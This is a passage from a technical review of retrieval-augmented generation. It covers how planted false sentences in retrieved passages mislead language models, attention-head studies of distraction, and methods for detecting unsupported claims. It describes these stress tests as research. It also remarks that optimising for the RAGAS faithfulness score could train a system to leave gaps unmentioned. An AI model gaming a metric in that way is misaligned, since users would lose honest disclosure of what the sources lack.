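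| 5 | Wrong | Planted wrong answer | No | Not counted |

The misleading rate is 1/4, or 25%. Accuracy on all five questions falls from 80% to 40%, but that drop includes question 4, where the model didn't give the planted answer.

Zhou and colleagues ran each question under two instructions. The document-first instruction tells the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth "even if the documents appear mistaken". The other lets the model use the documents but tells it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". They also moved the edited sentence to the beginning, middle or end of its passage.

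They tested fifteen systems: seven large models accessed through their developers' interfaces, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents. The agents had learned to search while answering through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but here they received fixed passages like the other systems. The table shows the misleading rate, in percent, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The last column gives the average gap between the two instructions in percentage points.

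| System | Documents first: beginning | Middle | End | Memory allowed: beginning | Middle | End | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.4 | 20.7 | 19.9 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 19.1 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Open 7–9B models (mean of 4) | 34.5 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 12.5 |
| Search agents (mean of 4) | 47.7 | 44.2 | 52.2 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 40.1 | 10.5 |

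The average gap across all fifteen systems was 10.9 points on SearchQA, 11.8 on TriviaQA and 13.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Every system also showed the gap on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. Human reviewers checked a sample of 1,000 edits and found that 88.1% met every criterion. Keeping only those edits raised the average gap on the sampled questions from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

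The direction of the gap is expected, because the document-first instruction asks for this behaviour. It is more surprising that GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer only about 20% of the time when told to follow the documents even if they looked mistaken. A developer who needs a model to follow a set of documents strictly can't assume that one sentence in the prompt will be enough.

The rates depend heavily on the set-up. With the document-first instruction, Llama 3 8B had an average misleading rate of 38.3% in the main TriviaQA test and 64.5% in a separate audit on 500 TriviaQA questions. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues made sure no other passage in the audit contained the correct answer. They also used a compressed version of the model and a different selection of questions. The gap between instructions was much steadier, at 12.3 points in the main test and 14.0 in the audit.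 Because set-ups matter this much, GPT-5.6's 20% is hard to compare directly with GPT-4o's 60.8% in ClashEval, or with the 75.4% of correct answers that a single false passage changed in MisleadQA.

### Where the false sentence stands

On average, the planted answer did the most harm at the end of the passage and the least in the middle. With documents first, the TriviaQA averages across all fifteen systems were 37.0% at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. The other two datasets showed the same order under both instructions. Individual systems often didn't follow this order, and position barely affected GPT-5.6 on TriviaQA.

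Zhou and colleagues checked the pattern on 300 questions with each of two models, comparing positions question by question. Under the document-first instruction, the end was worse than the middle by 10.9 and 9.6 points, and worse than the beginning by about 7. Only the effect of the end under that instruction is well established, because the difference between beginning and middle could have been chance, as could every position difference under the other instruction.

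This result doesn't fit the idea that models favour whatever is nearest the question. The RAG-Stress prompts put the question before the documents, so the end of a passage is further from the question and closer to where the model starts writing. MisleadQA also put the question first, yet the models it tested favoured the first passage. Moving a sentence within a passage differs from reordering passages, but Zhou and colleagues also moved whole passages in the audit, and the last position again had the highest rates.

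### Why the rates don't rank the models

Each model's misleading rate covers a different set of questions, because $K_M$ contains only the questions that model answered correctly without help. On the English medical set, $K_M$ contained 912 of 1,000 questions for GPT-5.6 and 541 for Mistral 7B. A smaller $K_M$ may consist mostly of questions about famous facts, and Xie and colleagues found that models give their remembered answer more often when the subject is popular. A low rate could therefore come from an easier set of questions.

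In the audit, the gap between instructions depended partly on which questions were used. Llama 3 8B's gap was 14.0 points on the 338 questions it had answered correctly, and 17.7 on the 232 that Qwen3 8B had also answered correctly. Qwen3's gap hardly changed, from 9.7 points on its own questions to 9.9 on the shared ones.

The search agents have the highest rates in the table, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of their reinforcement learning. They also differ from the other systems in their underlying models and in which questions they had answered correctly.

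### The case for following the documents

Longpre and colleagues treated the passage's answer as the one a model should ideally give. Someone who asks about the notice period in a contract wants the period in that contract, even if the model learned from thousands of other contracts that 30 days is usual. Context-aware decoding also favors the passages over what the model remembers, by increasing their influence on each token.

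News questions support this view strongly. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of them correctly without an article and 97.1% with the correct one. Models also seem to give up outdated answers fairly readily. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports that they rarely kept a wrong remembered answer when a real document gave the right one. That study always supplied a single relevant document containing the correct answer, so following it could not lead a model to a wrong answer.

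The RAG-Stress audit tested whether an instruction to put documents first brings a benefit to set against its harm. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B edited passages on questions they had answered correctly, and correct passages on questions they had not. All figures are percentages, with 95% intervals for the changes in points:

| Outcome | Model | Memory allowed | Documents first | Change |
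|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer replaced by the planted one | Llama 3 8B | 50.5 | 64.5 | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) |
| | Qwen3 8B | 54.2 | 63.8 | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Correct answer given after an initial failure | Llama 3 8B | 72.4 | 70.4 | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) |
| | Qwen3 8B | 72.9 | 73.0 | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

The document-first instruction clearly increased harmful replacement. There was no established improvement in correction, and the intervals are consistent with a gain of at most one or two points. The models apparently used correct passages about as well when the prompt let them rely on memory.

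This is a serious objection to telling a model to follow documents that look mistaken, at least for trivia. But the audit doesn't cover the cases where documents matter most. TriviaQA's questions are about settled public facts, whereas after a recent change of prime minister, a correct new document would contradict a firm but outdated memory. An instruction to prefer "well-known facts" could seriously reduce accuracy in such cases, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test it there.

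### The case for weighing documents against memory

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Astute RAG* that a generator should use either its own memory or the retrieved passages, whichever is more reliable for the question. They collected about 1,000 questions from four public datasets and retrieved ten passages for each with Google Search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 19.2% of the questions correctly either with the passages or without them, but not both. Its answer from memory was correct in 47.4% of these cases, and its answer with passages was correct in the other 52.6%.

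That near-even split is a good reason not to always follow retrieved text, though it doesn't mean that the passages were false half the time. Irrelevant passages can also make a model get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without them, and about a fifth of the questions had no passage containing the correct answer. The questions were also about public facts, which models remember relatively well.

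Their method, Astute RAG, has three steps:

1. The model writes a passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add.
2. It compares this passage with the retrieved ones, each labelled by source, and groups those that agree, separates those that conflict and drops the irrelevant ones.
3. It proposes an answer from each group and chooses the one that looks most reliable.

Using two calls to the model, Astute RAG raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 55.5% with ordinary RAG to 61.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 53.7% to 59.2%. On questions where Claude's two answers conflicted, it chose correctly about 80% of the time. In a test where every retrieved passage was unhelpful, ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points lower than the model did without passages, while Astute RAG came close to the no-passage score.

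Later results for Astute RAG are less favourable. Pham and Tran built GRACE, a test that keeps each question fixed and changes only the facts supplied from a knowledge graph. A system's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with withheld answers counting as zero. Across a mix of correct, incomplete, wrong and conflicting evidence, Astute RAG scored 21.7 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, about level with a plain prompt at 22.6. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 10.1, while the plain prompt scored 27.5. Wang, Wan and colleagues had warned that Astute RAG, their method, depends on a capable model.

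Pham and Tran also show why neither policy can win everywhere. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions for which the evidence gives the right answer, out of those for which it gives any answer. A fixed policy that scores $S(1)$ on right evidence and $S(0)$ on wrong evidence then has an overall score of

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

With Qwen, Astute RAG scored 40 when the evidence was right and −8 when it was wrong. Methods that followed the evidence scored 64 to 72 when it was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. If the evidence were right 90% of the time, a method near the middle of those ranges, with scores of 68 and −64, would average 54.8, compared with 35.2 for Astute RAG. If the evidence were right half the time, that method would average 2 and Astute RAG 16. The two would score the same if the evidence were right about two-thirds of the time, though a different penalty for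 wrong answers would change that threshold.

Their own system lets an operator specify $\pi$ and adjusts its trust in the evidence to match. It beat the best fixed method on GRACE by up to 26 points when the evidence was often wrong. In those tests, though, they set $\pi$ to the true share, which an operator would have to estimate. The system did worse than a plain prompt on housing law questions, scoring 2.0 against 11.4, because the Qwen model's memory was wrong 60% of the time there and so was little help.

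Following the documents is the better default for a company's contracts or a set of statutes, where the model's memory is mostly a source of error. Weighing the passages against memory makes more sense for public facts and open web search, where pages can be wrong about things the model answers reliably. But it reduces faithfulness, because the user can't use the passages to check an answer that overrides them.

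A generator could disclose the conflict by writing, "The newspaper gives September 2024, but the model's training data pointed to July." Pham and Tran's system presents both sources side by side in this way before it commits to one. RAG-Stress prompted models for a single short answer without explanation, so its misleading rates don't measure how often a model would have mentioned the conflict if allowed to.

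## What irrelevant and conflicting text does inside the network

Counting wrong answers shows how often passages mislead a model, but not how. To study how, researchers record the internal activations of models with public weights as they process a prompt. These recordings can show that part of the network behaves differently when an answer is unsupported, but that is only a correlation. To test whether that part affects the answer, researchers have to change it and run the model again.

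### The parts of the network

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for every token in the prompt. Each layer adds to these lists, and researchers call the running totals the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B, which several of these studies use, has 32 layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component:

- An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds a mixture of information from those tokens in the same proportions. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads.
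- A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It adds information that the model learned to associate with whatever is already there, and much of the model's memory seems to sit in these layers.

The next token comes from the last position. After the final layer, the model turns the list there into one score for each token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, $\ell$, and a function named softmax turns logits into probabilities:

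$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

A token can become less likely because its own logit falls or because other logits rise. Suppose "September" has a logit of 2 and the only other candidate, "November", has a logit of 0. The probability of "September" is then 88%. If the logit of "November" rises to 2, the probability of "September" drops to 50%, although its logit hasn't changed.

### Attention dilution

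Attention heads use the same softmax to turn scores into weights. Take a token that holds the evidence and scores 3 points above each of $N$ distractors. Its share of the head's attention is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^3}{e^3 + N}$$

If the relevant token's attention score is 3 points higher than each distractor's, it gets about 20 times the weight of each one, since $e^3$ is about 20. That gives it about 95% of the attention against one distractor, 50% against 20 and 17% against 100. To keep 95% against 100 distractors, it would need a lead of about 7.6 points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect softmax crowding and lists it among the reasons why models make poor use of very long prompts.

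This is an idealised head. Real distractors don't all have the same score, and a real model combines the output of hundreds of heads. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, relax the first assumption by letting the distractors' scores vary at random. The more distractors there are, the higher the best of them is likely to score. If the model needs to give the evidence at least half of the attention to beat its accuracy without evidence, $a_0$, its accuracy with $N$ distractors has a ceiling:

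$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{N}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the highest score the evidence can reach, $\sigma$ is the spread of the distractors' scores around zero, and $\Phi$ gives the chance that a single distractor stays below $\gamma$. With $a_0 = 0$, $\gamma = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the ceiling is 99.9% for one distractor, 87% for 100 and 26% for 1,000. These ceilings are loose because they account for only the strongest distractor and ignore the combined attention on the others.

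$N$ counts only the distractors that can score close to the evidence, so a thousand words about plum jam may matter less than three sentences about other libraries. Ghaffari and colleagues hid one fact in text from an old novel, along with decoys that used the same phrasing but gave different values. GPT-4o found the fact less often as the text grew longer. This result fits the theorem, but nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4o's attention weights.

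Dilution also can't explain all the harm from long prompts. Llama 3.1 8B still lost much of its accuracy when Du and colleagues masked the filler in their prompts so that it received no attention.

### Words in the prompt become more likely answers

A token that appears in the prompt gets a higher logit, even if it has nothing to do with the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* named this contextual entrainment. Putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. The tokens tested usually started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and appearing in the prompt could multiply these by 10 to 100. A random word will rarely become the answer, but the boost could matter for an answer that was already plausible, such as another library's opening hours when the question is about when a particular library opens.

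False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When a model was asked which continent Greece is in, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia".

The researchers then looked for the heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each head an on-off switch and used an optimisation procedure to find a small set that, when off, most favoured the correct token over the distracting one. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. One prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most likely answers with all heads on, but fell to 53rd and 68th with the 36 off. With those heads off, the model still did nearly as well on arithmetic, spelling and translation. Switching the heads off changed the answer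 probabilities, which is causal evidence that they contribute to the distraction.

The searches found a different set of heads for each type of question, from 30 for national languages to 110 for companies' products, which suggested that the heads were specific to a task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, ran similar searches in the same model on 19 types of relation and found much more in common. They scored each set by how much of the correct answer's lost lead returned when its heads were switched off, with 1 meaning all of it. A set of 80 heads found on a mixture of relations scored 1.46 on average, slightly more than the 1.40 for sets tailored to each relation. Heads that few of the searches found scored only 0.08. Scores above 1 mean that switching off the heads did more than undo the distraction, because the model then preferred the correct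 answer more strongly than it did originally.

Whole sentences show the same effect. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put "Paris is part of France" before the question of which country Tokyo is in, and ran similar tests with many other facts. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% for the base Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% for the instruction-tuned version. Most RAG systems use instruction-tuned models, so results from base models probably exaggerate the problem. In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads roughly halved the boost to the repeated sentence.

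Larger models are more resistant to some effects of text in the prompt and less resistant to others. Across 20 models with up to 72 billion parameters, Liu and Chu found that a true statement or an opinion in the prompt raised its own probability less as models grew, but raised the probability of other responses on similar topics more. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that in Pythia models, text related to the question raised the distracting token's logit by 4.78 at 410 million parameters and 3.69 at 12 billion, while the effect of irrelevant and random text grew with size.

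### The intrusion pathway

Entrainment explains how a word from the prompt gains probability. It doesn't explain why the correct answer's own logit should fall. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, investigated this with five open models, using the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" as their main example. They put different text in front of it and recorded the change in the logit of "Berlin":

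| Kind of text | Text placed first | Change in Berlin's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related fact | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Short irrelevant sentence | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Longer irrelevant sentence | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
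| False statement | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The fact about France helped, probably because it shows what kind of answer fits. The longer sentence about computers did almost as much harm as naming the wrong capital.

The averages over many facts are smaller. A short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models and raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5 7B. The drops overstate the damage, because the model's choice depends on the correct answer's lead over its rivals, whose logits often fell too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer's logit fell by 1.45, but its lead over the strongest rival shrank by only 0.28. With an irrelevant paragraph of about 100 tokens, the logit fell by 1.88 and the lead shrank by 1.20.

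Kukreja and colleagues trace the effect through the network in four steps:

1. **Feed-forward layers add associations.** They add related information at "Germany", and also at "Computers". The irrelevant sentence leaves the information at "Germany" almost unchanged, so "Berlin" doesn't lose support because the model's knowledge of Germany has disappeared.
2. **Some heads copy irrelevant words to the last position.** Kukreja and colleagues call this parroting. They swapped the information at one word while holding the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the new word.
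3. **Heads that pick out answers give irrelevant text little weight.** These heads sit in the middle layers. They gave about 1% of their attention to unrelated filler, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer in a matching sentence.
4. **Other heads, mostly in later layers, contribute less to the correct answer.** Kukreja and colleagues call them intrusion heads.

Intrusion heads, by definition, attend to the irrelevant text and contribute less to the correct answer. The study found that the information such a head takes from "Computers" promotes computer-related words but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin", the correct answer. "Berlin" loses support because the head's contribution from the question itself becomes weaker.

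A head that attends to "Computers" must attend less to something else. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, nearly all of that attention came from the marker that opens the text rather than from words in the question, so the irrelevant text doesn't seem to work by diluting attention to the question. Some of the loss also has little to do with what the irrelevant text is about, because the difference in support for the correct answer shrank considerably when Kukreja and colleagues compared that text with neutral filler of the same length.

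### Repairing the damage

If irrelevant text does its harm at a particular place in the network, replacing the activations there should restore the correct answer. Kukreja and colleagues ran the question with and without irrelevant text in front of it. In the run with irrelevant text, they replaced the last-position output of every attention head in the middle third of the layers with the same head's output from the run without it. In four models, this restored 41% to 90% of the logit that the correct answer had lost. In Qwen2.5 7B, it gave no reliable recovery with the long paragraph.

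When the prompt contained a gold passage, the same edit removed 33% to 87% of the passage's benefit, depending on the model. The clean run contained no passage, so the heads' outputs from that run lacked any helpful information from it as well as any harmful information. Kukreja and colleagues also tried blocking these heads' attention to the irrelevant text, but this barely helped. Much of the interference must therefore have reached the heads' outputs indirectly, through information that earlier components had already moved.

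Two other edits worked better on longer tasks. One replaced the entire list of numbers at the last position, in a late layer, with the list from a run without the distracting text. The other blocked about ten intrusion heads from attending to the context, after excluding heads that the model uses to retrieve answers. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each edit recovered:

| Task | Distracting text | Last position restored | About ten heads masked |
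|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC | A sentence in a maths problem | 108.8% | 58.5% |
| GSM-DC | Extra steps in a maths problem | 96.7% | 57.3% |
| HotpotQA | Extra Wikipedia paragraphs | 85.5% | 48.5% |
| PubMedQA | Extra medical abstracts | 99.3% | 63.3% |
| **Mean** | | **97.6%** | **56.9%** |

A distracting sentence cut Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM-IC from 66% to 38%. Masking the attention heads raised it to 51%, recovering 13 of the 28 lost points, or 46%. A recovery above 100% means that the edited model did better with distractions than the original did without them.

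The 97.6% recovery is less impressive than it looks because the edit in Llama 3.1 8B takes place at layer 30 of 32. By then the list at the last position largely determines the next token, so replacing it is close to copying the clean run's answer. The result still confirms that the damage reaches the answer through that position. But the edit requires a prompt without the irrelevant text, and anyone who has that prompt could use it instead.

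Kukreja and colleagues chose which heads to mask using simple factual questions, then masked the same set on all four tasks, without needing a clean run. HotpotQA is the closest of the four to ordinary RAG, because each prompt keeps two supporting paragraphs and adds others. Adding eight paragraphs lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and masking raised it to 47%. With four added paragraphs, masking left Llama's accuracy at 44% and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 50% to 46%.

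The average also depends on which conditions it includes. In a comparison limited to conditions where all the edits had results, masking recovered 45.3% on PubMedQA instead of 63.3%, which would lower the mean to about 52%.

The mask also does not distinguish useful text from irrelevant text, because it blocks the chosen heads from all of the context. This did little harm when a gold passage was the only text. When factual questions came with both a gold passage and irrelevant text, masking a similar set of 20 heads made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models. Retrieved passages usually include both, so the HotpotQA gains may not carry over to every RAG system.

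Kukreja and colleagues also compared the 20 strongest intrusion heads in Llama 3.1 8B with the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities, and found no overlap. Two random sets of these sizes would share less than one head on average, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that the model keeps the two functions separate.

### Accurate passages and unsupported answers

Models also write unsupported claims when every passage is accurate and relevant. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) attributes these claims to the model making too little use of what its attention heads copy from the passages, while its feed-forward layers add too much from memory.

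They measure the use of passages with an External Context Score. For each token $n$ that the model writes, and each attention head $h$ in layer $l$, they take the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention. They average those tokens' final-layer lists into a vector $e$, and compare it with the list $x_n$ for the written token:

$$\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n}{|e|\,|x_n|}$$

A high score means that what the model writes is close in meaning to the passage text that the head attends to.

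The other measure, the Parametric Knowledge Score, shows how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues take the residual stream before and after the layer and convert each into probabilities, as if it came from the end of the network. They then measure the difference between the two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, by their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

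The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and 1 when no token has a probability above zero in both. If a layer changed the prediction from 80% "September" and 20% "November" to the reverse, the divergence would be 0.28.

Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for supported answers than for answers with unsupported claims. The later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores for answers with unsupported claims. They also found that the heads usually attended to the right text, and that the model more often lost the information afterwards, while generating the answer.

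These are correlations, and the knowledge score is a rough proxy. A feed-forward layer could also change the prediction by combining two facts from the passages, which the score would count as memory. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure is exact.

They tested the account by disturbing the heads that copy text and amplifying the late feed-forward layers. Supported answers became less likely, and the same edits to other heads and layers had a smaller effect. This shows that the components matter for writing a supported answer, but not that they cause unsupported claims in an unedited model. There is better evidence for that from the opposite edit, since strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers somewhat reduced unsupported claims, as judged by GPT-4o.

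### Finding features and source sentences

Two papers at ICLR 2026 study the same process with other tools. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to look for signs of unsupported claims in the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the residual stream's list of numbers at each position into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. A single feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, which is rarely true of the original numbers.

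The RAGLens method records each feature's highest value anywhere in an answer. It keeps the features that best predict whether human annotators found unsupported claims, and adds up their contributions to score the answer. To compare methods, the researchers calculated the chance that a random answer with unsupported claims scores higher than a random answer without them. Guessing would give 50%. For answers by Llama 2 7B on one standard dataset, the result was 84% for RAGLens and 75% for ReDeEP. For Llama 2 13B, it was 90% for RAGLens and 82% for ReDeEP.

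The most informative features came from the middle layers, while ReDeEP emphasizes the late feed-forward layers. Both could be right if signs of an unsupported claim appear well before the layers that add most of the information from memory. The selected features also responded when Xiong and colleagues changed the facts in the passages. This connects the features to the retrieved text, but they could predict unsupported claims without causing them.

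Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, worked from correct answers and asked which sentence in the passages produced them. Their method removes one sentence $c_i$ from the context $C$ and measures how the probabilities change at every token $r_j$ of the same answer to a question $q$:

$$\text{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_j \text{JSD}\big(P(r_j \mid C, q),\; P(r_j \mid C \setminus c_i, q)\big)$$

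The sentence whose removal changes the probabilities most is the likely source. On Musique, where questions came with 94 sentences on average, this method identified the right sentence about 10.7% more accurately than earlier methods.

Removing a sentence from the prompt tests whether it affects the answer, but this test can miss a source when passages repeat each other. If two newspapers gave September as the library's reopening date, removing either sentence might change little because the other would still support the answer.

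Li and colleagues then removed the most important sentence and ranked attention heads and feed-forward layers by how much their output changed. This ranking is again correlational. They also report that adjusting the highest-ranked components reduced unsupported answers.

### Contradictory passages and larger models

Most of the causal evidence comes from small models:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Sizes for those changes | What they only measured |
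|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama See, Llama Do* | Switched off entrainment heads | 8B | Boost to words in the prompt, up to 13B |
| Zheng and Shi | Switched off shared and relation-specific heads | 8B | Overlap between sets of heads |
| Liu and Chu | Switched off shared heads | 7B to 9B | Boost to whole sentences, up to 72B |
| Kukreja and colleagues | Masked intrusion heads | 1.5B to 8B | Associations added to irrelevant words |
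| Sun and colleagues | Disturbed or reweighted heads and feed-forward layers | 7B to 13B | Context and knowledge scores |
| Xiong and colleagues | Facts in the passages | Not stated for this test | Features that predict unsupported claims, 0.6B to 13B |
| Li and colleagues | Removed sentences and adjusted components | 1.5B to 9B | How strongly components respond to evidence |

Kukreja and colleagues tried one edit, restoring the last position, on larger models. An irrelevant sentence cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on maths problems from 57.8% to 40.8%, and the edit raised it to 65.6%. The edit also worked in Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. But the researchers didn't mask intrusion heads in these larger models, so it is unclear whether a small set of heads has the same role there.

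Less is known about contradictory text. Some experiments use passages that contradict what the model learned in training. When Liu and Chu used a false statement about the place in the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", accuracy fell to 22.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 55.3% for its instruction-tuned version. *Llama See, Llama Do* also describes 2024 work by Jin and colleagues, which divided attention heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" by the source of information they draw on. This fixed division is hard to reconcile with entrainment heads that change from one relation to another, though the shared heads that Zheng and Shi found make it more plausible.

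None of these studies traced how a network processes two retrieved passages with incompatible answers. Contextual entrainment would probably make both "September" and "November" more likely, but it doesn't explain how the model would choose between them. Schuster and colleagues found that repeated text swayed the models they tested more than additional sources did. Entrainment might help explain this, since each copy gives the entrainment heads another place to copy from. Researchers could test this by switching off those heads while varying the number of copies.

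The evidence also doesn't cover reasoning models. Liu and Chu turned off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode to score the answers directly. The nearest evidence comes from the GSM-IC test, where two base models wrote out their steps before answering. Masking the intrusion heads raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 47% to 59%, close to its 64% without distractions. Longer reasoning could make the problem worse if the model wrote down the wrong library's hours, because those words could then influence later tokens too.

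## How unsupported claims are detected, and how common they are in cited answers

The usual way to detect unsupported claims is to split an answer into claims, test each one against the retrieved passages, and report the share that the passages support. Checking the text this way is easier than studying the model's activations, which requires weights that companies keep private for many of the most widely used systems.

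### From an answer to a score

Each claim should contain one fact and make sense on its own. "It reopened in September and opens on Sundays" becomes "The Alder Street library reopened in September" and "The Alder Street library opens on Sundays." Language models extract claims fairly well but miss some facts. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a model extracted 1,379 claims from 100 search answers. Two people checked the results and found only 24 faulty claims, but 273 facts had been left out. If any of those facts were unsupported, the later steps couldn't catch them.

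An entailment model can do the testing. It is usually a small classifier that reads a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The alternative is a judge model, prompted to decide whether the passages support the claim. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned a judge's reply into a score by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next word:

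$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. They accepted claims that scored at least 0.5.

If the checker reads the passages together, it can accept a claim that combines two of them, such as a claim about when *Parasite*'s director was born. If it reads them one at a time, it can show which passages agree with a claim and which contradict it, but it will reject the combined claim because neither passage supports it alone.

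RAGAS, the automatic faithfulness score that Mohammadi tried, uses a language model for both the splitting and the testing. If $S$ is the set of statements in the answer and $V$ is the set of those that the passages support, the score is

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Here is an invented answer to the library question: "The Alder Street library closed for repairs in March 2024. It reopened in September 2024 and opens on Sundays from noon. The passages don't give its Saturday hours."

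| Statement | Evidence | Counts as supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The library closed for repairs in March 2024 | Passage A gives this | Yes |
| It reopened in September 2024 | Passage C gives September, Passage D gives November | Yes |
| It opens on Sundays from noon | Passage B gives these hours for Alder Road | No |
| The passages don't give its Saturday hours | No passage contains this statement | No |

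Two of the four statements count as supported, so the score is 0.5.

### Honest gaps and contested claims

Mohammadi found that RAGAS penalises honest statements about gaps. Deleting the statement about Saturday hours would raise the score from 2/4 to 2/3, so a developer who tuned a system to maximise this score could train it to leave gaps unmentioned. Excluding such statements from the count fixes this example, but an answer made up entirely of them would then score 0/0 and need a separate category.

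Passage D contradicts the claim of full credit for September. ConflictScore addresses this kind of problem by counting contested claims. Jenkins and Cardei instead give the reader separate lists of the passages that support and refute each claim.

An entailment model scores every passage for both the supporting and the refuting list, and the method sets each list's cutoff using 2,000 claims with known evidence. To include a genuine supporting passage 95% of the time, it uses the cutoff that the best supporting passage clears for about 95% of those claims. It sets the refuting cutoff the same way. With both lists set to 95%, the method guarantees that both will contain a genuine passage at least 90% of the time. Jenkins and Cardei tested this on claims from VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions. Both lists contained a genuine passage for 92.1% of the 1,196 test claims with evidence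 on both sides.

The guarantee holds only if new claims resemble the ones used to set the cutoffs and if the retriever has found the evidence. On FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, the lists fell short of their target by up to 12.7 points. The guarantee also doesn't cover the verdict on whether the claim is supported, which depends on how accurate the entailment model is.

### Testing the checkers against human labels

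A checker's score means little until someone has compared its decisions with careful human ones. Researchers often do this with RAGTruth, a dataset that Niu and colleagues published in 2024. Human annotators read model-written summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data beside their sources, and marked the exact words that the sources didn't support. The labels show whether each marked detail contradicts the source or is absent from it.

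Mulakkayala and colleagues report that 943 of the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test set, or 35%, contain at least one span that people marked as unsupported. That share describes models that companies have long since replaced, but the marked spans are still useful for testing whether a checker finds the same problems that people do.

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen2.5 32B, with human labels on 6,921 claims. People had marked unsupported words in 1,206 of them, and the judge caught 86% of these. But it flagged 2,584 claims in all, and only 40% of its flags matched a human mark. Using the judge alone would therefore have given an unsupported claim rate of 37%, compared with 17% from the human labels. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the share of flags that matched a human mark to 46% but reduced the share of unsupported claims caught to 79%.

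The researchers matched claims to marked spans only approximately, and annotators may have missed some real problems, so the judge could be somewhat better than these numbers suggest. It also ranked claims well, rating a random unsupported claim as more suspicious than a random supported one 88% of the time. The judge would therefore be more useful for choosing which claims a person should read first than for estimating the overall percentage of unsupported claims.

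### Removing the passages to see what changes

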